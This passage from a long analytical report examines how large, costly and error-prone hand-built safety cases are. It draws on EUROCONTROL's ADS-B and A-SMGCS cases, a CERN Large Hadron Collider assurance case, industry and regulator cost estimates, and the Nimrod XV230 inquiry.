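Branch 1 is long because Caligaris compares radar with ADS-B one data item at a time. Radar measures an aircraft's position directly, whereas ADS-B depends on the aircraft's own estimate, normally from satellite navigation, so the aircraft must also broadcast an indicator of the estimate's quality. Caligaris then has to establish what quality is sufficient. At a range of 200 nautical miles, the less accurate of two reference radars can be off by 2,910 metres across its beam, and the better one by 776 metres. The en-route requirement for ADS-B, which comes from a separate analysis of how close two aircraft might get to each other, is an error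 of at most 0.5 nautical miles (926 metres) in 95% of reports.

Branch 6 is the shortest, although it covers whether a provider could build the system. Caligaris supports it by noting that the working groups included operational and technical experts and that most of the procedures resemble the radar procedures controllers already follow. This is reasonable evidence for the procedures but weak evidence for the equipment, which the case specifies only by function.

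### Four hazards become thirty targets

Branch 5 takes up the most pages because it covers four hazards, each defined by what the controller would see on the screen. Controllers and safety experts identified them in brainstorming sessions.

- **OH1:** one aircraft's position suddenly disappears.
- **OH2:** the positions of several aircraft disappear.
- **OH3:** the screen displays wrong positions for many aircraft over a wide area.
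- **OH4:** the screen displays a wrong position for one aircraft.

For most of these, it matters greatly whether the controller notices, so OH1 splits into a detected and an undetected case. OH2 has only a detected case, because Caligaris assumes that a controller will always notice when all the aircraft vanish from the screen. OH3 and OH4 each have three possible causes: a satellite positioning error that the aircraft's monitoring misses, a fault that corrupts a correct position, and a fault that corrupts the quality indicator. Each cause can be detected or undetected, so OH3 and OH4 contribute six cases each. That makes 15 cases, and each needs one safety target for en-route airspace and another for the airspace around airports, for 30 targets in total.

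The target for an undetected OH1 en route, where a controller doesn't notice that an aircraft has disappeared, comes from this calculation:

1. Air traffic management as a whole may contribute to one accident in 100 million flight hours.
2. A control unit in this airspace handles 30 aircraft an hour for 20 minutes each, which is 10 flight hours for every hour the unit operates. The limit becomes one accident in 10 million unit hours.
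3. Caligaris allots 35% of this to ADS-B and divides it equally among the seven cases that could cause an accident. Each gets 5%, or one accident in 200 million unit hours.
4. The analysts judged that one undetected loss in ten would lead to an accident. The loss itself may therefore happen once in 20 million unit hours.

Engineers then built a fault tree and calculated a rate of about one loss in 43 million hours, which meets the target. But several of the numbers behind this result are judgements. The 35% share is based on a description of the kind of airspace likely to adopt ADS-B. Caligaris describes the one-in-ten figure as giving "very little credit for providence", because the analysts assumed no help from collision-avoidance equipment or from pilots seeing each other.

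The calculated rates meet 29 of the 30 targets, many of them by a factor of a thousand or more. The exception is the loss of several aircraft near an airport, which has a calculated rate of 3.0 per 100,000 hours against a target of 2.9. Caligaris counts this target as met too, noting in a footnote that the difference is marginal.

A satellite error can make both the pilot's navigation and the controller's screen wrong, so that everyone involved believes all is well. Estimating how often this would end in a collision took an annex of its own. Analysts simulated eight situations, five with crossing tracks and three with parallel ones, and gave the aircraft random position errors. In 1.5 million runs, the closest any two aircraft came to each other was 1,500 feet. Caligaris concludes that a collision probability of one in 10 million is conservative.

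The simulation alone can't support the one-in-10-million estimate, which came from the analysis of close approaches. The simulation served as a cross-check. When an event doesn't occur in *n* independent trials, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that its probability is below about 3/*n*, which here is one in 500,000. The gap makes little practical difference, because even with a probability of one in 500,000, the calculated rate for a single aircraft would be better than its target by a factor of about 2,500.

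### Requirements, assumptions and ten drafts

The argument produces 65 numbered safety requirements and 26 numbered assumptions. Some requirements apply to people. For example, controllers must follow the international procedures. Others set numerical limits on equipment, such as how often ground software may fail to warn of a lost aircraft, which is at most once in 100,000 hours. The assumptions include that every aircraft carries ADS-B, that an en route sector never holds more than 15 aircraft at once, and that failure rates don't depend on the amount of traffic.

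A table at the end gives a reason to believe each of the 26 assumptions. For 18 of them, the reason is a reference to ED-126/DO-303, the joint European and American standard for this use of ADS-B. Four more rest on the agreement of the group that wrote the standard, which had members from about 30 organisations. Most of the requirements also come from the standard and keep their original numbers. Caligaris says that the case summarises and adapts this material. The 142 pages are thus mostly an argument based on evidence that other people had already collected, and the Monte Carlo annex is a four-page summary of an appendix to the standard.

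Even so, the document went through ten editions between June 2007 and August 2008. The first, dated 29 June 2007, contained only the structure of the argument. Three more within five weeks revised that structure and described the evidence each part would need. The September edition added detailed evidence, and the October edition was a full draft. Three editions in February 2008 dealt with comments from the programme's steering group and from within EUROCONTROL, and the August edition went to the regulator. The change record lists all sections as affected in every edition, so a conscientious reviewer had to reread the whole document each time.

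### What the 142 pages leave out

Three of the four claims beneath the top one have only the placeholder "tbd" in place of an argument. Caligaris's checklist against ESARR 4 has a "no" for three items: covering the complete life cycle, verifying that the system meets its requirements, and demonstrating that it will remain safe. The organisations that run air traffic control in each country are responsible for those three.

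EUROCONTROL had divided the work the same way for an earlier airport system, as its *A-SMGCS Levels 1 & 2 Guidance Material* (2005) explains. EUROCONTROL analyses the hazards and sets the safety requirements for a typical installation. Each provider confirms those results for its own site, then makes its own argument that it has installed the system correctly, can move to it safely and can manage the switchover. EUROCONTROL calls the preliminary safety case a subset of the eventual one. Some providers also keep a safety case for a whole control unit, which they have to update once the new system is running stably.

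Confirming the general results takes substantial work. Caligaris includes 50 guidance notes for providers, and most of them describe something to check, decide or add. A provider whose airspace contains some aircraft without ADS-B has to look for extra hazards, because the general case assumes every aircraft has it. A provider with a different minimum spacing has to reconsider the accuracy requirements. The notes also suggest that each provider reuse the seven-branch structure for its local argument and refer to the general case where nothing differs, which should keep the local version shorter.

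A small local difference can affect many parts of a safety case. Suppose a provider's airspace is half as busy, with 5 flight hours per hour of unit operation instead of 10. The permitted accident rate per flight hour stays the same, so the permitted rate per unit hour halves, and the target for undetected OH1 tightens from one loss in 20 million hours to one in 40 million. Quieter airspace therefore needs more reliable ground equipment, a warning given in one of the notes. The provider also has to recalculate the other en-route targets, rework the fault trees and check whether the 65 requirements are still strict enough.

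Countries outside Europe faced the same task. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the United Nations agency for aviation. Its *Guidance Material on Building a Safety Case* (2011) advises providers in Asia and the Pacific that a case may have several separate parts over a system's life. According to an ICAO meeting paper (2011), the guidance took its list of topics from a safety case that Australia's provider had written for ADS-B in upper airspace. That provider had been part of the group that wrote ED-126, but still needed a case for its own programme.

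No one has published a total for all these documents. As an illustration, if 30 providers each wrote a local case half as long as the general one, they would produce 2,130 pages altogether, not counting updates to cases in service.

### The other airport case

EUROCONTROL already had a preliminary safety case for surveillance on airport surfaces, the *A-SMGCS Levels 1 & 2 Preliminary Safety Case* (2006). The British air traffic provider NATS and the consultancy Helios Technology prepared it. A-SMGCS combines several sensors to display the position and identity of aircraft and vehicles on the ground, and warns controllers of possible collisions on the runway. The main text of the safety case ends on page 35. Thirteen annexes follow, and the last begins on page 123.

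The A-SMGCS document puts its hazards, safety targets, requirements and reliability analysis in annexes, while the non-radar case keeps most of its analysis in the main text. A manager could read the A-SMGCS argument in an afternoon without opening the annexes that a specialist needs. Comparing only the main texts would make the non-radar case seem several times larger, although the two documents do similar jobs.

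Unlike the non-radar case, the A-SMGCS case also includes evidence from a real installation. An annex of nearly 20 pages compares the requirements with the system's performance at London Heathrow. This makes the claim that the requirements are achievable more convincing than Caligaris's single page on realism does, but the results depend on Heathrow's equipment, how often visibility is poor there, how long aircraft spend on taxiways and how reliably controllers notice a failure. EUROCONTROL warns that some of these assumptions will probably not hold at other airports and tells each airport to check them.

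### Pages, nodes and references

Page count is the easiest measure of a safety case's size, but it depends heavily on presentation. Seven of the 142 pages in the non-radar case contain only a note that the page is intentionally blank. The list of 15 hazard cases appears in four tables, each with different columns, and the safety criteria are repeated at the start of most branches. This repetition helps a reviewer who opens the document in the middle, but it adds no new argument.

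Counting the nodes of a GSN diagram avoids those problems. The diagrams in the non-radar case contain 34 claims, 22 solutions and about a dozen items of context, criteria and assumptions. That is fewer than 70 nodes, compared with 506 for a safety case for the Large Hadron Collider. But all 22 solutions point to sections of the same document. The one for the hazard-cause claim, for example, stands for fault trees, internal safeguards and the standard's lists of basic causes. If Caligaris had drawn each of the 65 requirements as a claim with its own solution, the diagrams would have gained 130 nodes without any new evidence.

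Node counts also depend on the rules of the notation. Denney and colleagues define a safety case mathematically as a tree, in which a claim may rest on smaller claims only through a strategy node, and two claims can't share one item of evidence. Caligaris usually divides claims directly into smaller ones, so the same argument would need seven or eight extra strategy nodes under these rules. A report that supports five claims would have to appear as five nodes, although Denney and colleagues' own software is more lenient. Some tools can also fold a branch into a single box, which reduces the number of nodes on the screen without changing the argument.

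A third approach is to also count the material the case refers to. Denney and colleagues point out that, strictly, a safety case is the argument together with all the documents it refers to. The non-radar case lists only 16 references, but together they are long. For airport surfaces, the counterpart of ED-126 is EUROCAE's 268-page *Safety, Performance and Interoperability Requirements Document for ADS-B Airport Surface Surveillance Application* (ED-163, 2010). If the airport case relies on ED-163 as heavily as the non-radar case relies on ED-126, then ED-163 should be counted with the airport case, which brings the total to about 470 pages. That is close to the 2023 paper's figure of 500, though nobody has suggested that the figure was calculated this way.

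| Document | Year | Length | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-SMGCS preliminary case | 2006 | At least 123 pages | General argument, with evidence from Heathrow |
| Non-radar ADS-B preliminary case | 2008 | 142 pages | General argument about the specification |
| ED-163 | 2010 | 268 pages | Requirements for ADS-B on airport surfaces |
| Airport ADS-B preliminary case | 2011 | About 200 pages, according to Denney and colleagues | General argument for airport surfaces |

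Counting the referenced documents as well comes closest to measuring what an assessor has to check, since a claim that rests on ED-126 is only as good as the analysis in ED-126. But that count has no natural stopping point, because each standard cites others. The number of pages is a fair guide to how long a reviewer will spend reading the case itself, and the number of nodes to how complicated its reasoning is. None of these counts can be converted into another. The non-radar case has about two pages per node, but its realism branch has one claim and one solution on a single page, while its internal-failure branch has five claims and five solutions spread over 32 pages.

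### Does the case grow faster than the software?

One argument for faster growth is that components interact. Evidence about individual components grows in proportion to their number, but a safety argument must also cover how components affect each other. Going from ten components to twenty roughly quadruples the possible pairs to consider, from 45 to 190. Sivakumar and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, also attribute the difficulty of assuring complex systems to the number of components and the relationships between them, but they give no measurements.

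The non-radar case is an example of this, because its hazards combine several conditions. If the analysts found a fourth way for a position to be wrong, they would have to consider it for one aircraft and for many, both detected and undetected, which would add four hazard cases and eight targets. A third type of airspace would add 15 targets.

The targets are also linked, because the seven hazard cases that could cause an accident split ADS-B's share of the permitted risk equally. Each new case therefore reduces the risk allowed for the others. Near airports, the target for an undetected OH1 is one loss in 200 million hours, and the calculated rate is about one in 300 million. Four more such cases would tighten the target to about one in 314 million, and the calculated rate would miss it even though nothing about OH1 had changed. The analysts could avoid this by claiming a larger share of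 the total risk for ADS-B, but they would have to justify that too.

Growth is likely to be slower in practice. Most pairs of components never interact, and designers isolate critical ones so that an argument about one doesn't have to mention the others. A spreadsheet can quickly recalculate 30 targets, so people need to examine only those with little margin. Comparison with an existing system also makes the argument much shorter, as it does throughout the first four branches of the non-radar case.

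The amount of software may also be a poor predictor of a safety case's size. EUROCONTROL needed 142 pages before any provider had installed any software, because the hazards came from how controllers would use the information. In a car, a few thousand lines of code that operate the brakes need more safety argument than a few million that run the entertainment system. To settle the question, researchers would need to compare the size of the argument with the number of hazards and the amount of software across many finished projects. But complete cases are hard to find. Sivakumar and colleagues complain that researchers who propose new methods for systems with machine learning often publish only fragments of the safety case.

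## How much labour and money does a hand-built safety case take?

Companies seldom publish what their safety cases cost, partly because the cases themselves are confidential. *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* (2025), by Viger, Joyce and colleagues, has the best measurement so far. They wrote a safety case for part of the Large Hadron Collider, recorded their time, and called the cost negligible compared with that of the system. Sivakumar and colleagues, like many engineers, call writing safety cases by hand expensive and labour-intensive. The two assessments disagree less than they seem to, because Viger and colleagues counted only the work on the argument, while people who complain about the expense usually include the work of producing the evidence.

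### The Large Hadron Collider case

The collider at CERN, the European physics laboratory, sends two beams of particles in opposite directions around a 27-kilometre ring. A single proton beam carries about as much energy as an aircraft carrier moving at 12 knots, so a stray beam can do serious damage. The machine protection system monitors the ring and, if something goes wrong, diverts both beams into a large graphite block within 400 microseconds.

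Three engineers from Critical Systems Labs, a Canadian company that specialises in assurance cases, wrote the safety case with a doctoral student. The engineers had more than 25 years of combined experience with such cases. The team worked from public papers and reports and used eliminative argumentation, a notation that extends GSN with nodes for defeaters.

The team spent two weeks reading. Each member then took one of the system's four main subsystems and developed that branch of the argument over about seven weeks, and the team met twice a week to look for connections between branches. Five more engineers then reviewed the result for two weeks. The finished case had 506 nodes, including 146 claims, 105 defeaters and 70 items of evidence. The company's engineers consider that medium-sized, although it is larger than six of the seven industrial cases they had described earlier, which ranged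 from 14 to 513 nodes.

| Role | Work | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Junior engineer A | Writing the case | 28.0 |
| Junior engineer B | Writing the case | 28.0 |
| Senior engineer, full time | Writing the case | 31.4 |
| Senior engineer, part time | Review, verification and validation | 4.5 |
| Total | | 91.9 |

With eight-hour days, the total is about 735 hours, or 1.5 hours per node. Senior engineers did 39% of the work. The total includes time spent learning how the protection system works, so people who already knew it would have needed less. But the table has rows for only four people, so it seems to leave out most of the five reviewers' time and the time of the three CERN experts who checked the case afterwards.

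The team made 2,543 edits, about five per node. About a fifth of these added the 506 surviving nodes, and the rest were rewording, removals and replacements. Inconsistent vocabulary caused some of this rework. Early drafts used "signal", "communicate" and "provide" for the same transfer of information, and reviewers couldn't tell whether the differences were deliberate, so the team agreed on a set of terms and rewrote the argument to match.

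Viger and colleagues put the cost of the protection system at about $200 million, roughly 5% of the amount spent on materials for the whole collider. They don't put a price on the 91.9 workdays they spent on the safety case, but at an assumed $1,000 a day it would have cost about $92,000, or 0.05% of the cost of the system. Even at $2,000 a day, the share would be less than 0.1%. They also compare this time with the ten years CERN took to build the collider, but that comparison is less useful because ten years is calendar time and CERN had many people working at once.

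The percentage depends heavily on the system's price. The same $92,000 would be nearly 5% of a $2 million development budget. A cheap product with many hazards could need as long an argument as an expensive one.

Several features of the study probably kept the cost down:

- The protection system was already running, and its engineers had already explained most of their reasoning in print.
- Critical Systems Labs had audited parts of the system for CERN between 2009 and 2012.
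- The argument covers damage from stray beams but not the system's other main hazard, in which the magnets suddenly lose their superconductivity.
- CERN commented on the case once, whereas EUROCONTROL's non-radar case went through ten editions.

The team also produced none of the evidence. Its 70 evidence nodes refer to work that CERN had already done and paid for.

*ACCESS* (2024), which proposes a model-based method for building assurance cases, reports a much smaller experiment. An engineer working entirely by hand took 505 minutes to write a case with 102 elements for one subsystem, or about five minutes per element, against nearly 90 at CERN. Two engineers of similar expertise took 262 and 87 minutes using model-based tools, but only one person used each method, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the tools. The manual case probably took less time per element than CERN's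 because a single author working on a small subsystem has little to learn, no colleagues to coordinate with and no terminology to reconcile.

### The doubts the team recorded

One claim in the CERN case is that the system passes on the command to dump the beams in under 100 microseconds. One defeater is that damage to the loop carrying the signal could prevent this. The reply is that there are redundant loops, and that a damaged loop loses its signal, which itself triggers a dump.

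The team sorted the 105 defeaters by how well the public documents dealt with them. Three senior CERN experts then checked the list and moved 27 defeaters to a different category.

| How the documents treated the doubt | Team's count | After CERN's review |
|---|---|---|
| Described it and the safeguards precisely | 13 | 23 |
| Described it, with less obvious safeguards | 50 | 57 |
| Addressed it without spelling it out | 24 | 14 |
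| Did not explore it | 6 | 3 |
| Left it as a remaining risk | 9 | 7 |
| Not a relevant risk | 3 | 1 |

In the final count, CERN's experts already knew about 94 defeaters, the sum of the first three rows (the paper prints 95, an arithmetic slip). Ten more were relevant doubts that the public documents did not cover in detail, and one was irrelevant. Viger and colleagues present the ten as the main benefit of the exercise, but CERN may have dealt with some of them in internal documents, which the team did not use.

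The CERN experts could resolve five of the 15 doubts that had at first looked like gaps. Writing a safety case without the system's designers therefore takes extra work on problems that they could settle.

Viger and colleagues also calculate precision and recall. Precision is the share of the doubts the team considered relevant that CERN agreed were relevant. CERN agreed on all 102, so precision was 1. Recall is the share of all relevant doubts that the team had identified. CERN found six that the team had missed. The team had dismissed two of these as irrelevant and written three as claims, and one was new. Recall was therefore 102 out of 108, or 0.94.

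The recall figure is probably too high. CERN's experts reviewed an argument that somebody else had structured, which makes it easier to correct what is there than to notice what is missing. A doubt that neither group thought of doesn't lower the score. Viger and colleagues expect lower scores for systems still in development, because the documents would be less complete.

### What compliance adds to development

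The cost of evidence is harder to establish, because safety work is mixed with ordinary engineering and nobody has built the same product both with and without certification. Most published figures are rules of thumb from companies that sell certification services or tools.

Solcept's *What is the Development Effort?* is the most useful of these because it lists the estimates on which it bases its own. Solcept, a Swiss engineering company, estimates that well-organised development, with documented requirements, reviews and tests, takes 3 times as much effort as an ordinary product. Work at ASIL A or B, or at software Levels D or C, takes 5 times as much, and the strictest grades take 7 times as much. Much of the increase therefore comes from good engineering practice before any safety standard applies. Solcept's sources include the consultant V. Hilderman, the avionics manufacturer Rockwell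 Collins and an article on ISO 26262. The table compares their estimates, with a well-organised project as the baseline.

| Vendor estimate | ASIL A–B or software Levels D–C | ASIL C–D or software Levels B–A |
|---|---|---|
| Hilderman | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |
| Solcept | 1.7 times | 2.3 times |
| Rockwell Collins | 2.0 to 2.9 times | 4.4 to 6.4 times |
| Article on ISO 26262 | 1.5 to 4 times | 5 to more than 10 times |

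At the strict end, estimates of the extra effort range from 70% to more than 900%. Some of the spread comes from different baselines, since a company that already reviews and traces everything has less to add. AFuzion, an aviation consultancy, estimates that DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, raised initial avionics development costs by 20–40%, which is close to Hilderman's estimate. But the higher figures are not measurements either, and Solcept notes that Rockwell Collins relied on "industry averages" of unknown origin.

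Solcept also gives hours per thousand lines of code for the whole job, including writing the software. These range from 125 to 500 at the moderate grades and from 400 to 2,500 at the strict ones. For a quick guess, it suggests one hour per line. It expects making existing software safe to take almost as long as writing it from scratch, because the code usually has to be thoroughly restructured to meet safety requirements.

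Estimates in money are similar. Solcept cites a range of $25 to $100 per line from the software tool company Coverity, or $2.5 million to $10 million for 100,000 lines. Aviation Today's *DO-178C* attributes a figure of about $100 per line "in some cases" to Real-Time Innovations, which sells software with a ready-made package of certification evidence and so benefits if customers think producing their own is expensive. All these figures are precise enough to decide whether a project is affordable, but not to compare one way of working with another.

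### Which evidence engineers found costly

The best independent evidence dates from the late 1990s, when the FAA asked a team of software and safety experts to investigate complaints that its software approval process was slow and expensive. *Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification* (Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues, 1999) reports the answers of 300 developers, managers and certification specialists who worked with DO-178B. Respondents said how much each activity cost and how much of it their company would do if the guidance did not require it.

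| Activity | Called the cost substantial or worse | Would do as much, or almost as much, anyway |
|---|---|---|
| MC/DC | 75% | 24% |
| Traceability | 55% | 66% |
| Independent checking | 48% | 59% |
| Tool qualification | 40% | At most 37% |
| Quality assurance | 32% | 73% |

The second column of percentages matters most for working out what certification adds. Traceability is expensive, but two-thirds of respondents would do roughly as much of it without the standard, so the standard accounts for only part of its cost. Most companies would cut MC/DC back sharply, and 71% of the respondents with Level A experience said that they never or rarely found errors with it. However, 21 people said that it had revealed safety-critical errors, so its unpopularity doesn't mean that the work is wasted.

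Some of the work looked wasteful. Forty per cent of respondents said they produced at least some data only for certification and never used it in development. Over half had to make document updates near the end of a project that had no effect on the product's safety or maintenance. In most of those cases, the updates delayed approval. Hayhurst and colleagues warn that many respondents misunderstood what the rules required, so companies may have imposed some of this work on themselves.

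Companies with many approvals attributed less cost to quality assurance, probably because they spread the staff and procedures over more projects. Respondents also attributed less cost to independent checking as their experience with DO-178B grew. A company's first certification is therefore likely to be a poor guide to what later ones will cost.

The survey collected opinions rather than accounting records, and covered only American companies. Its sample was not random because no public list of people who do this work existed. Tools for measuring test coverage have improved since 1999, so MC/DC may now cost less.

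### Who writes safety cases, and when

For *The many faces of safety cases*, Stålhane and Myklebust (2023) interviewed 35 experts from 17 companies and organisations, mostly Norwegian and Swedish. More than 15 had written safety cases, more than 15 had assessed them, and about half had held more than one role. None did hands-on development work such as programming, so the interviews reflect the views of safety specialists, not of the colleagues who supply them with material.

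Someone in a reliability and safety department usually writes the safety case, and has to get the information from the development team. Stålhane and Myklebust ask whether it would be better for the people who already have the information to write it. They also report that people often see the work as bureaucracy that takes effort away from "real engineering work", which may explain why developers are reluctant to take it on.

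Thirteen of the 17 companies wanted to start the safety case as early as possible, but only three worked on it continuously alongside development. Viger and colleagues describe writing the case during development as standard practice. Judging by the interviews, people recommend this practice more than they follow it. Eleven companies would write the safety case before the safety plan, so that the claims determine which evidence to collect, and five would write the plan first.

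Engineers have long started safety cases late. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, in *Safety Case Development*, described engineers treating the safety case as a matter of presentation once the system was built. As a result, the case often left out the judgements made along the way, and only a few key people knew the reasoning. Reconstructing it later takes more labour, and may be impossible if those people have left. Wilson and colleagues also called safety cases "increasingly costly to produce", but gave no figures.

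Only five of the 17 companies said that writing a good safety case is time-consuming. Stålhane and Myklebust were counting remarks in group interviews, so the other 12 may have agreed without saying so. Still, if the writing were the main burden of certification, more companies would probably have mentioned it.

### What regulators expect it to cost

For its law on self-driving vehicles, the UK government estimated in 2022 that application fees and the safety case would together cost about as much as existing type approval for a new passenger car, which is £100,000 to £150,000. That range covers only what the Vehicle Certification Agency charges manufacturers for witnessing tests, administration and certificates. It leaves out test facilities, and the agency's fees are a poor guide to how long a manufacturer's engineers would spend writing a safety case. The government said it would assess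 the costs properly when it drafted the detailed regulations.

America's road safety regulator, NHTSA (2024), proposed a voluntary national programme for automated vehicles that would include an independent assessment of each applicant. It expected an application to cost $506,732 on average, and participation another $212,138 a year. Smaller operations would pay less, and NHTSA counted 25 potentially eligible companies with fewer than 1,000 employees. NHTSA also assumed that most of the required information would already exist or be planned, so the application cost is mainly for preparing and submitting material for outside scrutiny, on top of the cost of making the vehicle safe.

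NHTSA expects a voluntary safety self-assessment, a much simpler document written for the public, to take a company 600 hours and about $70,600 of labour. That is $118 an hour, or $941 a day, close to the rate assumed above for the CERN case.

One official estimate of the labour involved concerns infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and fluids into a patient's body. America's Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted manufacturers to submit an assurance case with each application to sell a new pump, and its draft guidance listed 56 hazards to address. The FDA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2014) reports that the agency allowed one hour per hazard in 2010, or 56 hours in total. The FDA doubled the figure to 112 hours after a commenter objected that engineers have to re-evaluate each hazard at several stages of development.

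Two more comments followed in 2013. One included an informal survey of manufacturers, who reported an average of 12.83 person-months and a maximum of 36. At 160 hours a month, the average is about 2,050 hours, 18 times the FDA's figure. The other comment gave an estimate of 560 hours for an experienced team, or ten hours per hazard.

The FDA kept its estimate of 112 hours. It dismissed the survey because the commenter had not explained the method or said how many hours made up a month. It rejected the 560 hours because they included gathering data from across product development and holding a review with several departments, which manufacturers already had to do under other rules. The FDA agreed from its own experience that assurance cases take a lot of time, but said that much of the effort goes into identifying hazards and finding ways to control them, which is required anyway. In 2017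 the FDA stopped publishing a separate figure, saying that its estimate for the whole application already included the assurance case.

### Why "expensive" and "negligible" can both be right

The FDA and the manufacturers agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about which hours to count towards the safety case. The choice of which hours to count also explains most of the differences between the other estimates.

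| What the estimate counts | Example | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Extra work of presenting the argument | FDA, infusion pump | 112 |
| Learning the system, then writing and reviewing the argument | CERN | About 735 |
| The argument, plus gathering data and reviewing it across departments | Infusion pump, experienced team | 560 |
| All development, including tests and other evidence | Solcept, strictest grades | 400 to 2,500 per thousand lines of code |

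The argument can be a small part of the total effort even when it takes months. Suppose a brake controller has 20,000 lines of code at ASIL D. Solcept's range implies 8,000 to 50,000 hours of development. By Solcept's factors, four-sevenths of those hours, or roughly 4,600 to 28,600, are extra effort compared with a well-organised project that has no safety requirements. An argument as large as CERN's would take 735 hours, between 3% and 16% of the extra effort. The lower share could be considered negligible but the higher one could not, and both depend on a vendor's rule of thumb.

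Whether the evidence belongs in the cost of a safety case depends on what the developer would do without one. A car maker that already follows ISO 26262 only has to add the argument, while a company new to safety work must also produce the evidence. *Service Dependability with Continuously Revised Assurance Cases by Multiple Stakeholders* (2015) describes developers and operators of an IT service who wrote their first assurance case. After a lecture of about an hour on GSN, none of them had trouble reading the diagrams, and drawing the argument took little effort. The hardest part was collecting evidence, which they had not planned for, because they had made claims in the argument without preparing anything to support them.

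## How often are hand-built safety cases wrong?

Nobody has published a general error rate for safety cases. The evidence consists of a public inquiry into one disastrous case, a small study of the reasoning in three others, and lists of recurring problems that regulators have compiled without counting how often each occurs. This shows that serious errors get past reviewers, but not how often.

### Clerical errors, reasoning errors and errors of substance

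The brake controller's safety case could contain three kinds of error. A clerical error is a fault in the documents, such as a broken reference, an outdated version or a claim with no evidence attached. A reasoning error is a bad step in the argument. The evidence may be genuine but fail to support the claim, or the claim may depend on an assumption nobody wrote down. An error of substance is a mistake about the system or its surroundings, such as a missed hazard or a risk the analysts rated too low.

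| Kind of error | Example | Can software find it? | What a reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical | Sn1 points to a test report for an earlier software version | Usually, if a database holds the links and version numbers | Patience, and access to the documents |
| Reasoning | Tests with one faulty sensor support a claim about any sensor fault | Sometimes, if the error has a recognisable form | Skill in argument, and some knowledge of the field |
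| Substance | The hazard analysis missed water in a connector | Rarely, because the documents agree with each other | Knowledge of brakes and of how people use cars |

The *Tornado Safety Case Report* (2004), for a British combat aircraft, lists typical clerical gaps in an annex of unfinished work. The team still had to complete and confirm the references to management systems for 14 numbered goals, and it had not yet defined the safety targets for Goal 0. A simple script could have found the missing references, but an engineer would have to judge whether the completed ones were adequate. Because the team declared these gaps, readers knew not to rely on those parts of the argument.

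Software can also spot missing evidence when a standard lists what is required. In *Preventing Omission of Key Evidence Fallacy in Process-based Argumentations*, Ul Muram, Gallina and Gómez Rodríguez deal with arguments that a developer followed a standard's process. They point out that such an argument can't ensure that the evidence is sufficient to support the claim, so a safety case may include every required document and still have too little evidence.

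The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives inspectors of Britain's nuclear sites a list of common problems that includes all three kinds of error. Some safety cases have no clear trail from the main document to the evidence. In others, an early section assumes two safety systems are far enough apart to survive the same fire, and later sections treat this as fact. Analysts sometimes assess an earthquake and a tsunami separately, although one can cause the other. Another weakness ONR describes is that operators approve the many documents in a large safety case one at a time, then assume the whole is sound because each part has a signature. ONR doesn't say how many of the cases it has assessed had any of these problems.

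### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire in flight over Afghanistan after fuel reached a very hot air pipe in the lower fuselage. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led an independent inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In its executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he concludes that a carefully prepared safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

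The safety case was prepared between 2001 and 2005. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases and a project team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Some hazards were both, including H73, the one that destroyed the aircraft.

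Other entries were simply false.

| Claim in the safety case | Actual condition |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the bay | The bay had neither |
| The hot pipe was in use only while the engines started | Crews used it routinely in flight to supply extra air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the pipe's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places, and was missing from some parts |
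| A fuel coupling would leak about once in a million flying hours | By 2006 there was about one leak a fortnight |

These are substantive errors, and a reviewer with only the documents could not have found most of them. A mechanic or flight engineer could have corrected several from memory. But nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' home base, helped prepare the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. They would also have had trouble reading it, because the full version could be opened only from one computer terminal at a BAE Systems site.

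The open hazards were different because anyone could have counted them. According to Haddon-Cave, BAE Systems deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left open when it handed over the work in 2004. The project team failed to read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. A clerical check at that point would have caught the fatal hazard, H73, even if the checker knew nothing about fuel systems. The same check would have missed it later, because the project team went through the outstanding hazards and rated H73 "Tolerable", which would have made the log look complete.

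Haddon-Cave traced these failures to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. BAE Systems' *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009) acknowledges failings in how the company applied its internal procedures, accepts full responsibility for them and apologises.

The Nimrod case can't be used to estimate an error rate, because investigators examined it only after the aircraft had crashed. But Haddon-Cave claimed that its faults were common in military safety cases, and he told nuclear engineers in a speech that they went beyond the military. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he recalls that Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash heard similar complaints that railway operators relied on outside consultants and wrote safety cases mainly to comply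 with the regulations. A former railway inspector told that inquiry that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. The diagnosis is more credible because the two inquiries reached it in different industries, although both began with an accident. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly.

### Fallacies in three published arguments

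*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) reports a search for reasoning errors in industrial safety cases that had not led to an accident. The team, from the University of Virginia and NASA, had previously analysed the failure of an altitude warning system that contributed to a major airline accident, and suspected that faulty reasoning was common in safety arguments.

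Researchers found eight publicly available safety arguments and chose three that a reader without expert knowledge could follow. One supported EUROCONTROL's plan to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft. Another concerned a radioactive waste store in the Opalinus Clay, a Swiss rock formation. The store had to meet its safety requirements for ten million years. The third was a preliminary study of treating Europe's airspace as a single system. Two of the researchers read each argument separately, marked the steps they thought fallacious, then met to agree on a list.

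| Safety case | Part reviewed | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Agreed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced vertical separation | 9 pages of GSN | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Opalinus Clay | 22 pages of prose | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole airspace | 2 pages of GSN | 10 | 8 | 14 |

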